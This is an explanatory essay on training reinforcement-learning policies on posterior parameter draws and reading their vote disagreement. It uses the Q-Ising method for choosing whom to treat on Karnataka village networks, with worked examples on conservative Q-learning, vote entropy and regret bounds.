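# Disagreement among policies trained on posterior draws, and when it should make a learned policy cautious

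## What are posterior draws, policies and votes?

Training policies on posterior draws is a way to find out how far a learned decision rule depends on quantities that the data leave uncertain. When an analyst fits a statistical model to limited data, many values of its parameters remain plausible. The analyst samples several of these values instead of keeping one best estimate, trains a separate decision rule with each, and counts each rule's choice in a given situation as a vote. Near-unanimity suggests that the uncertain quantities make little difference to the choice. Scattered votes suggest that the choice depends on which of the plausible values is true, and that caution may be wise before acting on it.

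In *Dynamic Treatment on Networks*, Nar, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such a set of rules to choose whom to treat on a social network. They wrote that an allocation with dispersed votes "warrants caution", but did not test whether dispersed votes predict poor results. Most of the evidence on that question comes from related methods, whose rules differ because each learned from a different resample of the data or started training from different random numbers.

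### One planner, three groups

Suppose a planner is promoting a savings account in a town whose residents fall into three groups, A, B and C. Each month the planner can afford to send an adviser to only one group. People who open an account influence their neighbours, and some account holders later drop out, so the best group to visit changes during the campaign.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, the *state* is the information the planner uses to decide, for example the share of each group that holds an account at the start of the month. The *action* is the choice of group. The *reward* is the quantity the planner wants to be large each month, here the share of the whole town with an account. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. "Visit A until half of it has joined, then visit B" is a policy, and so is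 a neural network that takes the three shares as input and outputs a group's letter.

The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected total future reward of taking that action and acting well afterwards. Suppose that a visit to A would bring in thirty accounts this month and lead to nothing more, while a visit to B would bring in twenty now and another forty next month as neighbours follow. A has the larger immediate reward and B the larger Q-value. Learning algorithms exploit a recursion that Q-values obey:

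Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + ψ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s and a are the current state and action, r is the reward that follows, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. The discount factor ψ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Good estimates of Q give a policy, which is to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

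### Learning from a fixed record

Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from a fixed record of past decisions, without new experiments. It is useful because learning Q-values by trying actions and observing the results is often unacceptable. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medicine, where treating patients with a half-trained policy is unacceptable but treatment histories already exist. To improve on the recorded decisions, offline reinforcement learning has to estimate what would have happened under decisions that nobody took. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, name two difficulties. The record may contain few examples of some states and actions, and the learned policy may lead to a different mix of states and actions from the one in the record.

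Thin coverage adds noise and also makes a planner more likely to choose rare actions. Suppose that the three groups are equally worth visiting, that a single outcome has a standard deviation of 1, and that the record contains 100 visits to A, 100 to B and 4 to C. The average outcome then has a standard error of 0.1 for A and for B, and 0.5 for C. A planner who picks the group with the highest average will pick C about 46% of the time, and A and B about 27% of the time each. When the planner picks C, its average overstates its true value by about 0.4. Each average is unbiased before the planner chooses. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) explain in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* that the problem is a spurious correlation between the choice and the error. Here, the planner picks C when chance has made its average too high.

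The error grows over several periods. The recursion takes a maximum over next actions, including actions that never appear in the record for that state, and the estimates for those actions are guesses. The maximum tends to select guesses that are too high, so the learned policy chooses actions for value that does not exist, as *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes. A planner who could experiment would visit C, see the poor result and lower the estimate, but a planner with only a fixed record cannot make that correction.

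The usual remedy is pessimism. For a one-period choice, *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) describes subtracting a penalty from each action's average and picking the action with the highest result. The penalty shrinks as the number of trials grows. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, puts it at roughly 1/√n, where n is how often the record shows that action in that state. In the example, A and B would each lose 0.1 and C would lose 0.5, so C would be picked only if its recorded average were more than 0.4 above both of the others. Nar and colleagues trained their policies with a pessimistic method, conservative Q-learning, which lowers Q-values in general and raises them again for actions in the record.

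### Plausible parameter values

The planner may also have a model of how accounts spread. Its parameters might include the chance that a resident of C opens an account after a visit and the strength of neighbours' influence. Bayesian statistics uses a probability distribution to describe the remaining uncertainty about these parameters, given the data. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value was before the data were seen, multiplies it by the probability of the observed data under each value, and rescales the result to sum to one. The resulting distribution is the *posterior*, and a *posterior draw* is one set of parameter values sampled from it.

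*Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 2011; first appeared in 1999) describes the simplest case, a single unknown probability of success. The draws scatter around the observed success rate, and the scatter shrinks as the number of trials grows. If 6 of 10 visited residents of C opened an account, and every probability was equally plausible beforehand, the draws have a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so draws of 0.45 and 0.70 are both unremarkable. If 600 of 1,000 opened one, the standard deviation falls to 0.015.

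Statisticians can rarely sample by formula from the posterior of a model with many interacting parameters, so they use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a guided random walk through parameter values. In its simplest version, a program proposes a small move and compares the posterior density at the new point with the density at the current one. It always accepts a move to higher density, and accepts a move to lower density with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the current one. The rescaling constant, usually the hard part to compute, cancels out of that ratio. In the long run, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the points it visits after an initial stretch can serve as draws. Nar and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a variant that uses the slope of the density to make longer moves.

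The spread of the posterior is *parameter uncertainty*, which more data could reduce. Outcomes also vary by chance, and that uncertainty remains even for someone who knows every parameter exactly. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan give the example of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. A well-trained predictor will always call heads and be wrong on 45% of flips, and more training will not lower that error rate.

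They then imagine four models, each with its own estimates of the probability of heads for a red, a blue and a green coin. For the red coin, the estimates are 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60, so every model predicts heads, although each flip is close to a toss-up. For the blue coin, they are 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55. A blue flip is about as random as a red one, but the models split two against two because their estimates lie on both sides of one half. For the green coin, they are 0.48, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, and the models split three to one, even though a green flip is the most predictable of the three when averaged over the models. Disagreement in this example comes only from the parameter uncertainty that changes the decision. Similarly, in the planner's case, two draws can differ widely on C's response to a visit and still both favour A.

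### From draws to votes

The method joins these pieces in four steps.

1. Draw parameters. Fit the model to the record and take a number of posterior draws. Nar and colleagues report that 10 to 20 are enough for a stable result, and they used 20.
2. Train one policy per draw. Every training run uses the same past actions and rewards, but a different set of parameter values. In the network study those values enter through the state, which includes a model-based forecast of adoption in each group. The resulting per-draw policies form a *policy ensemble*, a set of policies for the same task.
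3. Count votes. When a decision is due, look up the action that each policy gives for the current situation. The action with the most votes is the ensemble's choice.
4. Read the spread. If most policies agree, act on the majority. If the votes scatter, treat the choice as sensitive to parameter uncertainty.

Reading the spread requires a number. The *vote share* of an action is the fraction of policies that choose it. The lead of the top action is its share minus the share of the runner-up. *Vote entropy* takes in all the shares at once. With v for the share of each action, it is

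H = −Σ v ln v,

where the sum runs over the actions and an action without votes contributes zero. The natural logarithm gives the result in units called nats. Entropy is zero when all policies agree and largest when the votes divide evenly. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan divide it by the logarithm of the number of voters or the number of options, whichever is smaller, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. For 20 policies and three actions the divisor is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats.

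Suppose that 19 policies vote for A, one for B and none for C. The entropy is −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20 nats, or 18% of the maximum. The single vote for B contributes three quarters of that entropy. A split of 8, 7 and 5 votes gives an entropy of 1.08 nats, or 98% of the maximum.

| Votes for A, B, C | Lead of the top action | Vote entropy (nats) | Share of maximum entropy |
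|---|---|---|---|
| 19, 1, 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 18% |
| 8, 7, 5 | 0.05 | 1.08 | 98% |
| 10, 10, 0 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 63% |
| 8, 6, 6 | 0.10 | 1.09 | 99% |

Lead and entropy usually move in opposite directions, but they can rank the disagreement in two states differently. A tie between A and B with no votes for C has the smallest possible lead but only moderate entropy, because the votes are split between just two options. Votes of 8, 6 and 6 have a larger lead and almost the highest possible entropy. The lead is more useful for judging how easily the majority could flip, and entropy for judging how many options still have support.

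Both measures discard the Q-values behind the votes, so a policy whose Q-value is slightly higher for A than for B casts the same vote as one whose Q-value is much higher for A. A vote share of 0.95 for A also doesn't necessarily mean a 95% probability that A is the best action.

### An earlier use of committees

Vote entropy comes from a different task, choosing which examples a person should label for a learning program. In *Query by committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) proposed training several learners on the same data, then requesting a label for the example on which they disagree most. In the two toy problems they analysed, this made the error on new examples fall exponentially with the number of labels. With randomly chosen examples, the error fell much more slowly, as an inverse power of that number.

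Elie, Hillairet and colleagues (2021), in *Fair active learning*, credit the entropy measure to a 1995 paper by Dagan and Engelson and also describe committees whose members learn from resampled copies of the data, a common substitute when sampling from the posterior is too hard. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan instead sampled their committee members from the posterior. The members tagged English words by part of speech, and the program requested labels where they disagreed. The program reached a given accuracy with far fewer labelled examples than training on all the text required.

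Disagreement in that setting prompts a request for the right answer, which narrows the posterior, and a needless request uses up one label. A planner with a fixed record has no one to supply the right answer. The adviser has to go somewhere this month, and the outcome will show how that visit went, but not how the other two would have gone.

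## How was the method built and tested on village networks?

Nar and colleagues call their method Q-Ising, after Q-learning and the Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets whose direction depends on that of their neighbours. Q-Ising fits a model of this kind to the record of one network, uses the fitted model to condense the network's state into a few numbers, and then learns a policy by offline reinforcement learning. In each period the policy picks one group, and one household in that group receives the treatment.

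Nar and colleagues use an example with three households and two periods to prove that the treatment with the best immediate result can be the wrong one. Households X and Y are neighbours who always drop out after one period, while Z has no neighbours and never drops out. Treating X brings in X at once and, with probability ρ, Y as well, so the immediate value of treating X is 1 + ρ, compared with 1 for Z. Treating one of this pair in each period yields 2 + 2ρ in total. Treating Z first and X second yields 3 + ρ, because Z still counts in the second period. This total is higher whenever ρ is below 1.

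### The adoption model

The model gives each household i a probability of being an adopter in period t:

P(yᵢ,ₜ = 1) = σ( β₀ + β₁ dᵢ,ₜ + β₂ yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + Σⱼ γᵢⱼ yⱼ,ₜ₋₁ )

In this equation, y is 1 for an adopter and 0 for anyone else, d is 1 if the planner treats the household in this period, and the sum runs over the household's neighbours j. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. For example, −2 becomes 0.12, 0 becomes 0.5 and 2 becomes 0.88. The intercept β₀ sets the chance of adoption for an untreated household with no past adoption and no adopted neighbours. The other parameters are the effect of treatment (β₁), the tendency of last period's adopters to remain adopters (β₂) and the influence of neighbour j on household i (γᵢⱼ).

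There can be many influence terms, and most may be close to zero, so Nar and colleagues estimated an inclusion probability for each one, the probability that the influence is real and not negligible. The usual tool is a spike-and-slab prior, under which each γ comes from one of two bell curves centred on zero, a narrow one for negligible effects or a wide one for real effects. If the curves have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1 and are equally likely beforehand, an effect of 0.1 has an inclusion probability of 14%, and an effect of 0.5 has one above 99.9%.

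Nar and colleagues fitted the model in two ways. For the basic version of Q-Ising, they used EMVS, an algorithm that estimates the single most probable set of parameters. For the ensemble, they ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for 500 iterations, used the first 300 to tune the sampler, and kept 200 draws.

The village estimates had the expected signs. Every community had a negative intercept, a strongly positive treatment effect and a positive persistence term, and persistence was weaker where the simulation made people drop out more often. The largest influence terms came from the communities where adoption spread fastest.

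### From households to a state

A network of 500 households has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible patterns of adoption, far too many for a policy to treat each as a separate state. Q-Ising instead describes each group of households with two numbers, so four groups give a state of eight numbers. The first number is the share of the group's households that had adopted in the last period. The second is the model's forecast of adoption in the current period if the planner does nothing, averaged over the group. The model makes this forecast by setting the treatment term in its adoption formula to zero.

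The forecast depends on the posterior draw. In an example with three households, the intercept is −2 and the persistence effect is 2. One draw puts the influence of each neighbour at 0.5, and another puts it at 1.5. Household 1 has not adopted but has two neighbours that have. Its forecast is σ(−2 + 2 × 0.5) = σ(−1) = 0.27 under the first draw and σ(−2 + 2 × 1.5) = σ(1) = 0.73 under the second.

| Household | Adopted last period | Adopted neighbours | Forecast with influence 0.5 | Forecast with influence 1.5 |
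|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | no | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 3 | yes | 1 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Group | share 0.33 | | average 0.34 | average 0.56 |

A policy trained with the first draw therefore receives the pair (0.33, 0.34) for this group, and a policy trained with the second receives (0.33, 0.56), although the village is in the same condition. The two policies can still choose the same action, because both learn from the same recorded rewards and a flexible learner can link that action to 0.34 in the first policy and to 0.56 in the second.

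The forecast also reflects how many neighbours each adopter has, which the share does not. An adopter with fifteen neighbours adds as much to the share as an adopter with one, but the first raises fifteen households' forecasts and the second raises only one.

### Conservative Q-learning

A penalty based on how often the record shows an action in a state requires counting. The states in Q-Ising are lists of averages that hardly ever repeat exactly, so there is little to count. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the counting by putting the pessimism into the training objective. For a version with a fixed list of actions, the loss for one recorded step is

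½ [ Q(s, a) − target ]² + α [ ln Σ_b exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a) ]

where a is the recorded action, b runs over all available actions, and the target is the recorded reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action. The squared term penalises departures from the recursion that Q-values should obey. The second bracket is the conservative penalty, and α sets its weight. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the logarithm in it as a soft maximum, since it lies close to the largest Q-value when one action stands out.

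Suppose the current estimates in some state are 2.0 for group A, 1.5 for B and 3.0 for C, and the record shows a visit to A. The soft maximum is 3.46, so the penalty is 3.46 − 2.0 = 1.46. During training, the slope of the penalty pushes A's estimate up with a force of 0.77 and pushes B's down with 0.14 and C's down with 0.63. C falls faster than B because its estimate is higher. If the record also contained many visits to C in similar states, those steps would push C's estimate up again, but without such support a high estimate keeps falling.

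Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, the average Q-value of the actions a policy takes does not exceed the policy's true value. Individual Q-values can still be too high, particularly for actions that are common in the record. They also proved that the method widens the gap in Q-values between recorded actions and those with little support, which makes the policy less likely to choose an overrated action.

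The fixed-action version was tested on recorded play of five Atari video games. With 1% of the recorded data, it scored 14,012 on Q*bert and 61 on Breakout. The better of two earlier methods on each game scored 384 and 11, respectively. With 10% of the data, it still led on three games but fell behind on Seaquest and Asterix.

*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) calls the method one of the most widely adopted baselines in the field. Its known weakness is excessive caution. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the weight has to keep the estimates conservative without making them uselessly pessimistic. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) propose a successor that learns from several recorded steps at a time, which reduces the excess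 pessimism. They report that it scores better than single-step methods on a standard set of tasks.

In Q-Ising the opposite problem seems more likely, because the penalty is weak. Nar and colleagues set α to 0.1 and used records in which a random policy had picked each group with equal probability. *An Investigation of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Factorisable Action Spaces* (2024) shows that the conservative penalty is identical to the loss used to train a program to imitate the record. Imitating uniformly random choices means giving every group the same Q-value, so here the penalty makes the Q-values more similar.

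In a state where the record covers all groups equally and the Q-values differ by much less than 1, minimising the penalised loss divides every gap between them by 1 + α, or 1.1. A gap of 0.010 between two groups becomes 0.009, and their order stays the same. Gaps in the villages are likely to be this small, since the reward is the share of households that have adopted, and one more adopter among 223 households adds only 0.0045. The penalty can still matter where chance left some group unvisited in part of the record. Elsewhere, Q-Ising with this setting is probably close to ordinary Q-learning.

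The Q-function was a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. Nar and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.8, so a reward ten periods away counts 11% as much as an immediate one. The tests ran for 25 periods, but a policy trained this way gives little weight to rewards more than ten periods away.

### The synthetic network and the villages

Nar and colleagues simulated adoption with an epidemiological model in which people can catch a disease, recover and catch it again. In each period, current adopters first drop out with some probability, then the planner's treatment turns one non-adopter into an adopter, and finally every adopter has a chance to pass the product to each neighbour who lacks it. If a household without the product has two neighbours who are adopters, and each has a 10% chance of passing it on, the household adopts with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The logistic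 model can only approximate this rule.

The first test network had 500 nodes in four blocks, two of about 187 nodes and two of about 63. Any two nodes had a 10% chance of a link if they were in the same block and a 1% chance if they were in different blocks. Adopters in the small blocks had a probability of 0.10 or 0.12 of passing the product to each neighbour in each period, and a probability of 0.2 of dropping out. In the large blocks, these probabilities were about 0.01 and 0.4.

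With these numbers, treating the best-connected people is a mistake. A node has about 22 links on average in a large block and about 11 in a small one. But a treated node in a small block directly brings in more than two others within its own block before it drops out, while one in a large block brings in about half a person. Nar and colleagues say they designed the process so that rules based on the number of links would fail. They gave their planner data from 100 periods of random treatment, then tested it on 25 new periods starting from zero adoption, with 50 repetitions.

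The second set of tests used the structure of real social networks. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2013), in *The Diffusion of Microfinance*, surveyed villages in the Indian state of Karnataka before a microfinance lender began working there. They asked about twelve kinds of relationship, such as who visits whom, who lends to whom and who prays together, and linked two households if a member of one had any of these ties to a member of the other. The 43 villages that the lender entered averaged 223 households, with almost 15 links per household. The detailed interviews covered about 46% of households, so the networks are missing some links.

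Banerjee and colleagues also recorded who took up microfinance, with average take-up of 18.5% among households without a village leader. Q-Ising's tests do not use those decisions. Nar and colleagues instead simulated adoption on the village maps. They split each village into communities with an algorithm that groups closely linked households, merged any community of fewer than 10 households into the largest one, and kept the 42 villages that had at least two communities.

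Each community had its own rates of spread and dropout, which the planner did not know. In the first community, in order of size, a household had a 1% chance of passing the product to each neighbour, and the dropout rate was 50%. In the second, these rates were 50% and 90%. A treated household with ten neighbours in the second community would immediately gain about five adopters, but nine in ten of those would drop out at the start of the next period, before they could influence anyone else. In the first community, it would gain an average of 0.1 adopters per period. A good policy has to return to communities where the product spreads quickly often enough to replace those who leave, and move on when few non-adopters remain there.

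The planner in each village learned from 500 periods of random treatment, or almost 42 years of data if a period is a month. The actual lender started in 2007, and Banerjee and colleagues finished collecting data in early 2011. Nar and colleagues suggest treating the record as the history of a similar earlier product, and acknowledge that the method needs a long record. Their planner therefore had far more data than most real campaigns would have, and the posterior after a short campaign would probably be wider.

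### Rewards in the tests

Nar and colleagues compared Q-Ising with a random choice of group and with rules based only on the network map. The degree rule treats the household with the most links. The degree-bin rule goes through the communities in turn and treats the best-connected untreated household in each. The LIR rule chooses households that have more links than those around them, so that the treatments do not all land in one dense cluster. They also compared Q-Ising with plain DQN, which uses the same offline learning without the model's forecast.

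On the synthetic network, the random policy beat most of the map-based rules because it sometimes targeted the small, fast blocks by chance. Plain DQN learned roughly the same order of priority as Q-Ising, but adoption grew more slowly at the start. Nar and colleagues conclude that the forecast is most useful early in a campaign.

The village results are more mixed. The table gives the average share of adopters per period in six of the villages, chosen to show the range.

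| Village | Random | Degree | Degree-bin | Plain DQN | Q-Ising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.069 | 0.074 | 0.057 | 0.061 |
| 16 | 0.042 | 0.107 | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.089 |
| 33 | 0.057 | 0.066 | 0.078 | 0.108 | 0.098 |
| 37 | 0.069 | 0.082 | 0.079 | 0.128 | 0.124 |
| 39 | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.067 | 0.103 | 0.107 |
| 41 | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0.045 | 0.046 |

Across 41 of the villages, Q-Ising beat degree-bin in 27, lost in 11 and tied to three decimal places in 3. Q-Ising averaged 0.063 and degree-bin 0.055. The simple degree rule beat Q-Ising in 9 villages, sometimes by a wide margin, as in village 16, possibly because a degree rule selects the household to treat, while Q-Ising selects only the community and the household is then chosen at random. Q-Ising's advantage over degree-bin was also smaller in villages whose communities had few links between them, with a correlation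 of about −0.5. The choice of which community to treat first matters less when adoption rarely spreads between communities.

Plain DQN did slightly better than Q-Ising. It had the higher average in 21 of the same 41 villages, Q-Ising did in 12, and they tied in 8. The overall averages were 0.065 for DQN and 0.063 for Q-Ising. Many of the differences are tiny, and the 50 runs repeated the test but not the training, so training again could reverse some of them. There is still no sign that the forecast raised rewards in the villages.

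That result affects how much weight to give the votes. The posterior draws affect the policies only through the forecast. If a policy does as well without the forecast, the 20 policies in the ensemble differ in an input that contributes little to good decisions in these villages. The synthetic test with 100 periods suggests that the forecast may be more useful when the record is shorter, but Nar and colleagues did not vary the length of the village records.

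### The regret theorem

Nar and colleagues also proved an upper bound on regret. In their theorem, regret is the value a learned policy loses compared with the best policy that uses the Q-Ising state. The proof replaces conservative Q-learning with pessimistic value iteration, the algorithm from *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*. That algorithm works backwards from the last period. In each period it estimates Q-values by linear regression and subtracts a penalty:

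Q(s, b) = φ(s, b)ᵀ w − c √( φ(s, b)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, b) )

Here φ is a list of features of the state and action, w holds the fitted weights, c is a constant, and Λ is a matrix that grows as the record covers more combinations of features. If the features only indicate which group the planner visits, the square root reduces to 1/√(n + λ), where n is the number of recorded visits to that group and λ is a small constant. Pessimistic value iteration subtracts the square-root term, while learners that can experiment often add it as a bonus to encourage them to try rare actions.

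With high probability, the bound is

regret ≤ 2c · U + C ( Δ + H ε_lin + H L ε_θ )

for a campaign of H periods and a constant C. U adds up the square-root terms along the path that the best policy would follow, so thin data hurt the bound only in states and actions that a good policy would reach. Δ is the cost of describing the network by group averages, plus the cost of any difference between how the old and new policies pick households within a group. ε_lin is the error of the linear regression. ε_θ is the error in the estimated adoption parameters, and L measures how strongly that error disturbs the regression. Nar and colleagues assume that the disturbance stays under control with high probability; they do not derive it from the adoption model.

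The bound is too loose to guarantee much in the villages. Δ includes a term H² ε_P, where ε_P is the largest error in the probabilities that the group-level description assigns to the next period's state. With H = 25 periods and an error of 0.01, that term is 6.25, while Q-Ising's total reward over a 25-period village test averaged about 1.6. The theorem is more useful as a list of the ways the method can lose value.

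The bound represents parameter uncertainty as one number, ε_θ, rather than a set of draws. The theorem covers a single pessimistic policy that computes its states with the true adoption parameters when deployed. It does not cover a majority vote, and none of its terms depends on how much policies disagree.

### Twenty policies and their votes

For draw p, the program computes the forecasts for the whole record with that draw's parameters, rebuilds the list of states, and trains a policy π⁽ᵖ⁾ on them. In symbols, the majority vote is

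π_ens(s) = the group k that maximises Σₚ 1{ π⁽ᵖ⁾(s) = k }

The expression in braces equals 1 if policy p chooses group k and 0 otherwise. The formula has a single state s for all the policies, although each learned from its own version of the state. Presumably, each policy should receive the forecast from its own draw. If they all received the same forecast, some would get inputs on a scale they had not seen in training, and the policies might disagree for that reason alone.

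Nar and colleagues trained 20 policies in about 20 minutes on a computer with an Apple M1 chip, after about a minute of sampling. The computing time is modest for a problem of this size and grows in proportion to the number of policies.

Nar and colleagues show the votes for one village during a simulated campaign. In the early periods, the policies were nearly unanimous and chose communities where adoption spreads fast. Once most people in those communities had adopted, the votes split among several alternatives. The main text describes the periods with split votes as close to a critical threshold, and the figure caption describes them as periods when the options are nearly equivalent.

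The early agreement may be partly due to the starting point. In the first test period nobody has adopted, so the persistence and neighbour terms in the forecast are zero and only the intercept remains. An intercept of −2.0 gives a forecast of 0.12, and one of −2.2 gives 0.10. Two draws with very different values for neighbours' influence can therefore give their policies almost the same state. As adoption spreads, those differences start to affect the forecasts, so the votes are more likely to diverge even if the choice has become no riskier.

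Nar and colleagues used the single EMVS estimate for the rewards in the village table and report no reward for the majority vote, so it is unknown whether voting among 20 policies does better or worse than one policy. They also did not test whether scattered votes go with poor decisions. A simulation could test this, because the experimenter can return to the same moment in a campaign, treat each community in turn, and measure how much adoption was lost by following the majority's choice.

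## What does the share of votes for an action measure?

The share of votes for an action estimates the probability that the action is best, given the data, if two conditions hold. Each posterior draw must specify a complete model of the decision problem, including the effects of every action, and each policy must be optimal in its own draw's model. Q-Ising satisfies neither condition, so its vote shares should not be interpreted as estimates of this probability.

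### The ideal case

Write θ for a posterior draw and Q_θ(s, a) for the Q-value of action a in state s if θ were the truth. A policy that is optimal under θ votes for the action with the highest Q_θ. The posterior probability that action a is best is

P(a is best in s | data) = ∫ 1{ a has the highest Q_θ(s, ·) } p(θ | data) dθ

where the term in braces equals 1 for draws that favour a and 0 for the rest. Each independent draw produces a vote for a with exactly this probability, so the share of votes approaches it as the number of policies grows.

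Suppose one month of the savings campaign remains and the planner must choose between A and C. The planner knows that a visit to A succeeds half the time. Of 10 recorded visits to C, 6 succeeded. If every success rate for C was equally plausible beforehand, the posterior gives a 73% chance that C's rate is above one half, so about 14 or 15 of 20 policies would vote for C. If 600 of 1,000 visits had succeeded, nearly all 20 would vote for C.

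Thompson sampling, a 1933 strategy for learners that can experiment, chooses each action with this same probability. As *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) describes it, the learner draws a parameter value from the posterior and takes the action that would be best if that value were true. In the example, it would visit C 73% of the time. It would still occasionally try actions that are probably worse, and may find that they are better than they seemed. A planner who follows the majority vote visits C every time and uses the 73% only to measure doubt.

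In *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, Guo, Ho and Singh (2025) give the formal version for sequences of decisions. They sample Q-values from a posterior and show that acting on one sample amounts to choosing each policy with the posterior probability that it is optimal. For small problems with Gaussian noise, they also derive an exact formula for this probability. The formula has one term for every way of assigning a best action to each possible next state, so 20 next states with three actions each produce 3²⁰ terms, or about 3.5 billion. Counting the votes of sampled policies approximates the probability with much less computation.

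All the draws can vote for the same action even when the Q-values are almost unknown. In an example from Guo and colleagues, one action gives a reward of −1 and leaves the decision-maker in the same state, and another ends the task. The record contains only the first action. Its Q-value is −1 plus the Q-value of the best action in that state, so it can never be the best, and the Q-value of ending the task must be exactly 1 higher. Every draw therefore favours ending the task, although nobody has observed the reward for it and its Q-value could be almost anything.

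A vote share also describes only one state at a time. Suppose that in each month of a 25-month campaign, 18 of 20 policies choose the same action. The two that differ can change from month to month, so every policy may depart from the majority at least once. In that case, the majority's plan would not be optimal under any of the 20 draws.

Thompson sampling avoids such mixtures by choosing one policy for a whole episode, as *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) explains. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) illustrates the problem with mixing using a chain of states whose far end gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. The only sensible plans are to leave at once or to go all the way. A learner that makes a new draw at every state has a 50% chance of leaving at each one, so it completes a chain of five steps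 about 3% of the time, compared with 50% for a learner that keeps its first draw.

### Draws as simulators or as features

An analyst can use a posterior draw as a simulator by setting the parameters to the drawn values, simulating the consequences of each action and training a policy on the simulated experience. If residents of C respond strongly to visits under that draw, visits to C produce good results in the simulator and the policy learns to make them. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses sampled models in this way to generate outcomes missing from the record, but trains one policy on all the models together.

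In Q-Ising, a draw changes only the forecasts in the state, and these forecasts leave out the treatment terms. Nar and colleagues include one term for the direct effect on the treated household and another for the immediate effect on its neighbours. The effect on neighbours is more important for choosing a community in the village simulations, where treatment always succeeds. Two draws that differ only in these effects give identical forecasts, and therefore identical training data.

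Luck in the recorded rewards affects every policy alike, so it doesn't show up as disagreement. In the one-month choice between A and C, all 20 policies trained as in Q-Ising learn from the same 6 successes in 10 visits. Each puts C's value at about 0.6 and votes for C, so the vote is unanimous, whereas an ideal ensemble would split 73 to 27.

Uncertainty about treatment effects can still affect the votes indirectly, because the parameters are correlated in the posterior. In some draws, a weak effect of treated neighbours may be offset by a strong influence of earlier adopters, which does enter the forecast. The size of this indirect effect depends on the correlations, which have no fixed relation to how much the treatment effects matter for the choice.

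Nar and colleagues' design has an advantage over training in a simulator, which reproduces every error in the adoption model, so a policy can learn to exploit those errors. In Q-Ising, the policies learn from rewards that actually occurred, and the model only has to supply useful forecasts. But this means the vote share measures how sensitive the choice is to those forecasts, and the planner can't read it as the probability that the choice is best.

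### Draws from an approximate posterior

Using simulators doesn't guarantee meaningful vote shares either, because the draws may come from a poor approximation to the posterior. Exact sampling is rarely feasible for large neural networks, so researchers often use a handful of separately trained networks instead. Wang, Chen and Murphy (2024), in *Model-based Policy Optimization under Approximate Bayesian Inference*, give an example with two models, each with its own optimal policy. The true posterior gives the first model a probability of 2/3 and the second 1/3, but the approximation puts all its weight on the second. Every vote then goes to a policy with only a 1/3 probability of being optimal. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, is ln 3, the largest value possible in this example.

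Wang and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the regret of a learner that samples its policies from an approximate posterior. The bound includes a penalty for each episode that is proportional to the square root of the divergence. If the approximation never improves, the total penalty grows in proportion to the number of episodes, while the rest of the bound grows with the square root of that number.

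To remedy this, they train several policies for each sampled model, using a mixture of simulated and real experience. The policies can then differ even when the sampled models are too similar. In a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright, regret was lowest with about 40% to 50% real experience and highest with none.

Lin and colleagues start with equal weights on a set of learned models, then give more weight to those whose predictions are consistent with the learner's current Q-values. These weights are also not an ordinary posterior, and votes that use them would partly measure agreement with the learner's own estimates.

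Q-Ising is probably less exposed to this problem because its adoption model is a logistic regression sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which targets the exact posterior. But the sampler's run was short, and if it missed part of the posterior, the vote shares would be biased.

### Seed noise

Neural network training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two policies trained with the same draw can vote differently. With only one policy per draw, we can't distinguish this seed noise from parameter uncertainty. A vote of 12 to 8 for A could mean that A is best under 60% of the draws, or that every policy had a 60% chance of settling on A, whatever its draw.

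A nested design can separate the two explanations. For each draw, the analyst trains several policies with different seeds. In a given state, let q be the fraction of seeds under one draw that lead to a vote for A, and let q̄ be the average of q over the draws. Then

q̄(1 − q̄) = variance of q across draws + average of q(1 − q) within draws

The left side is the total variance of a vote. On the right, the variance across draws reflects parameter uncertainty, and the average variance within draws reflects seed noise. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) splits the variance of a network's predictions in the same way, into one part from the data and another from the training procedure.

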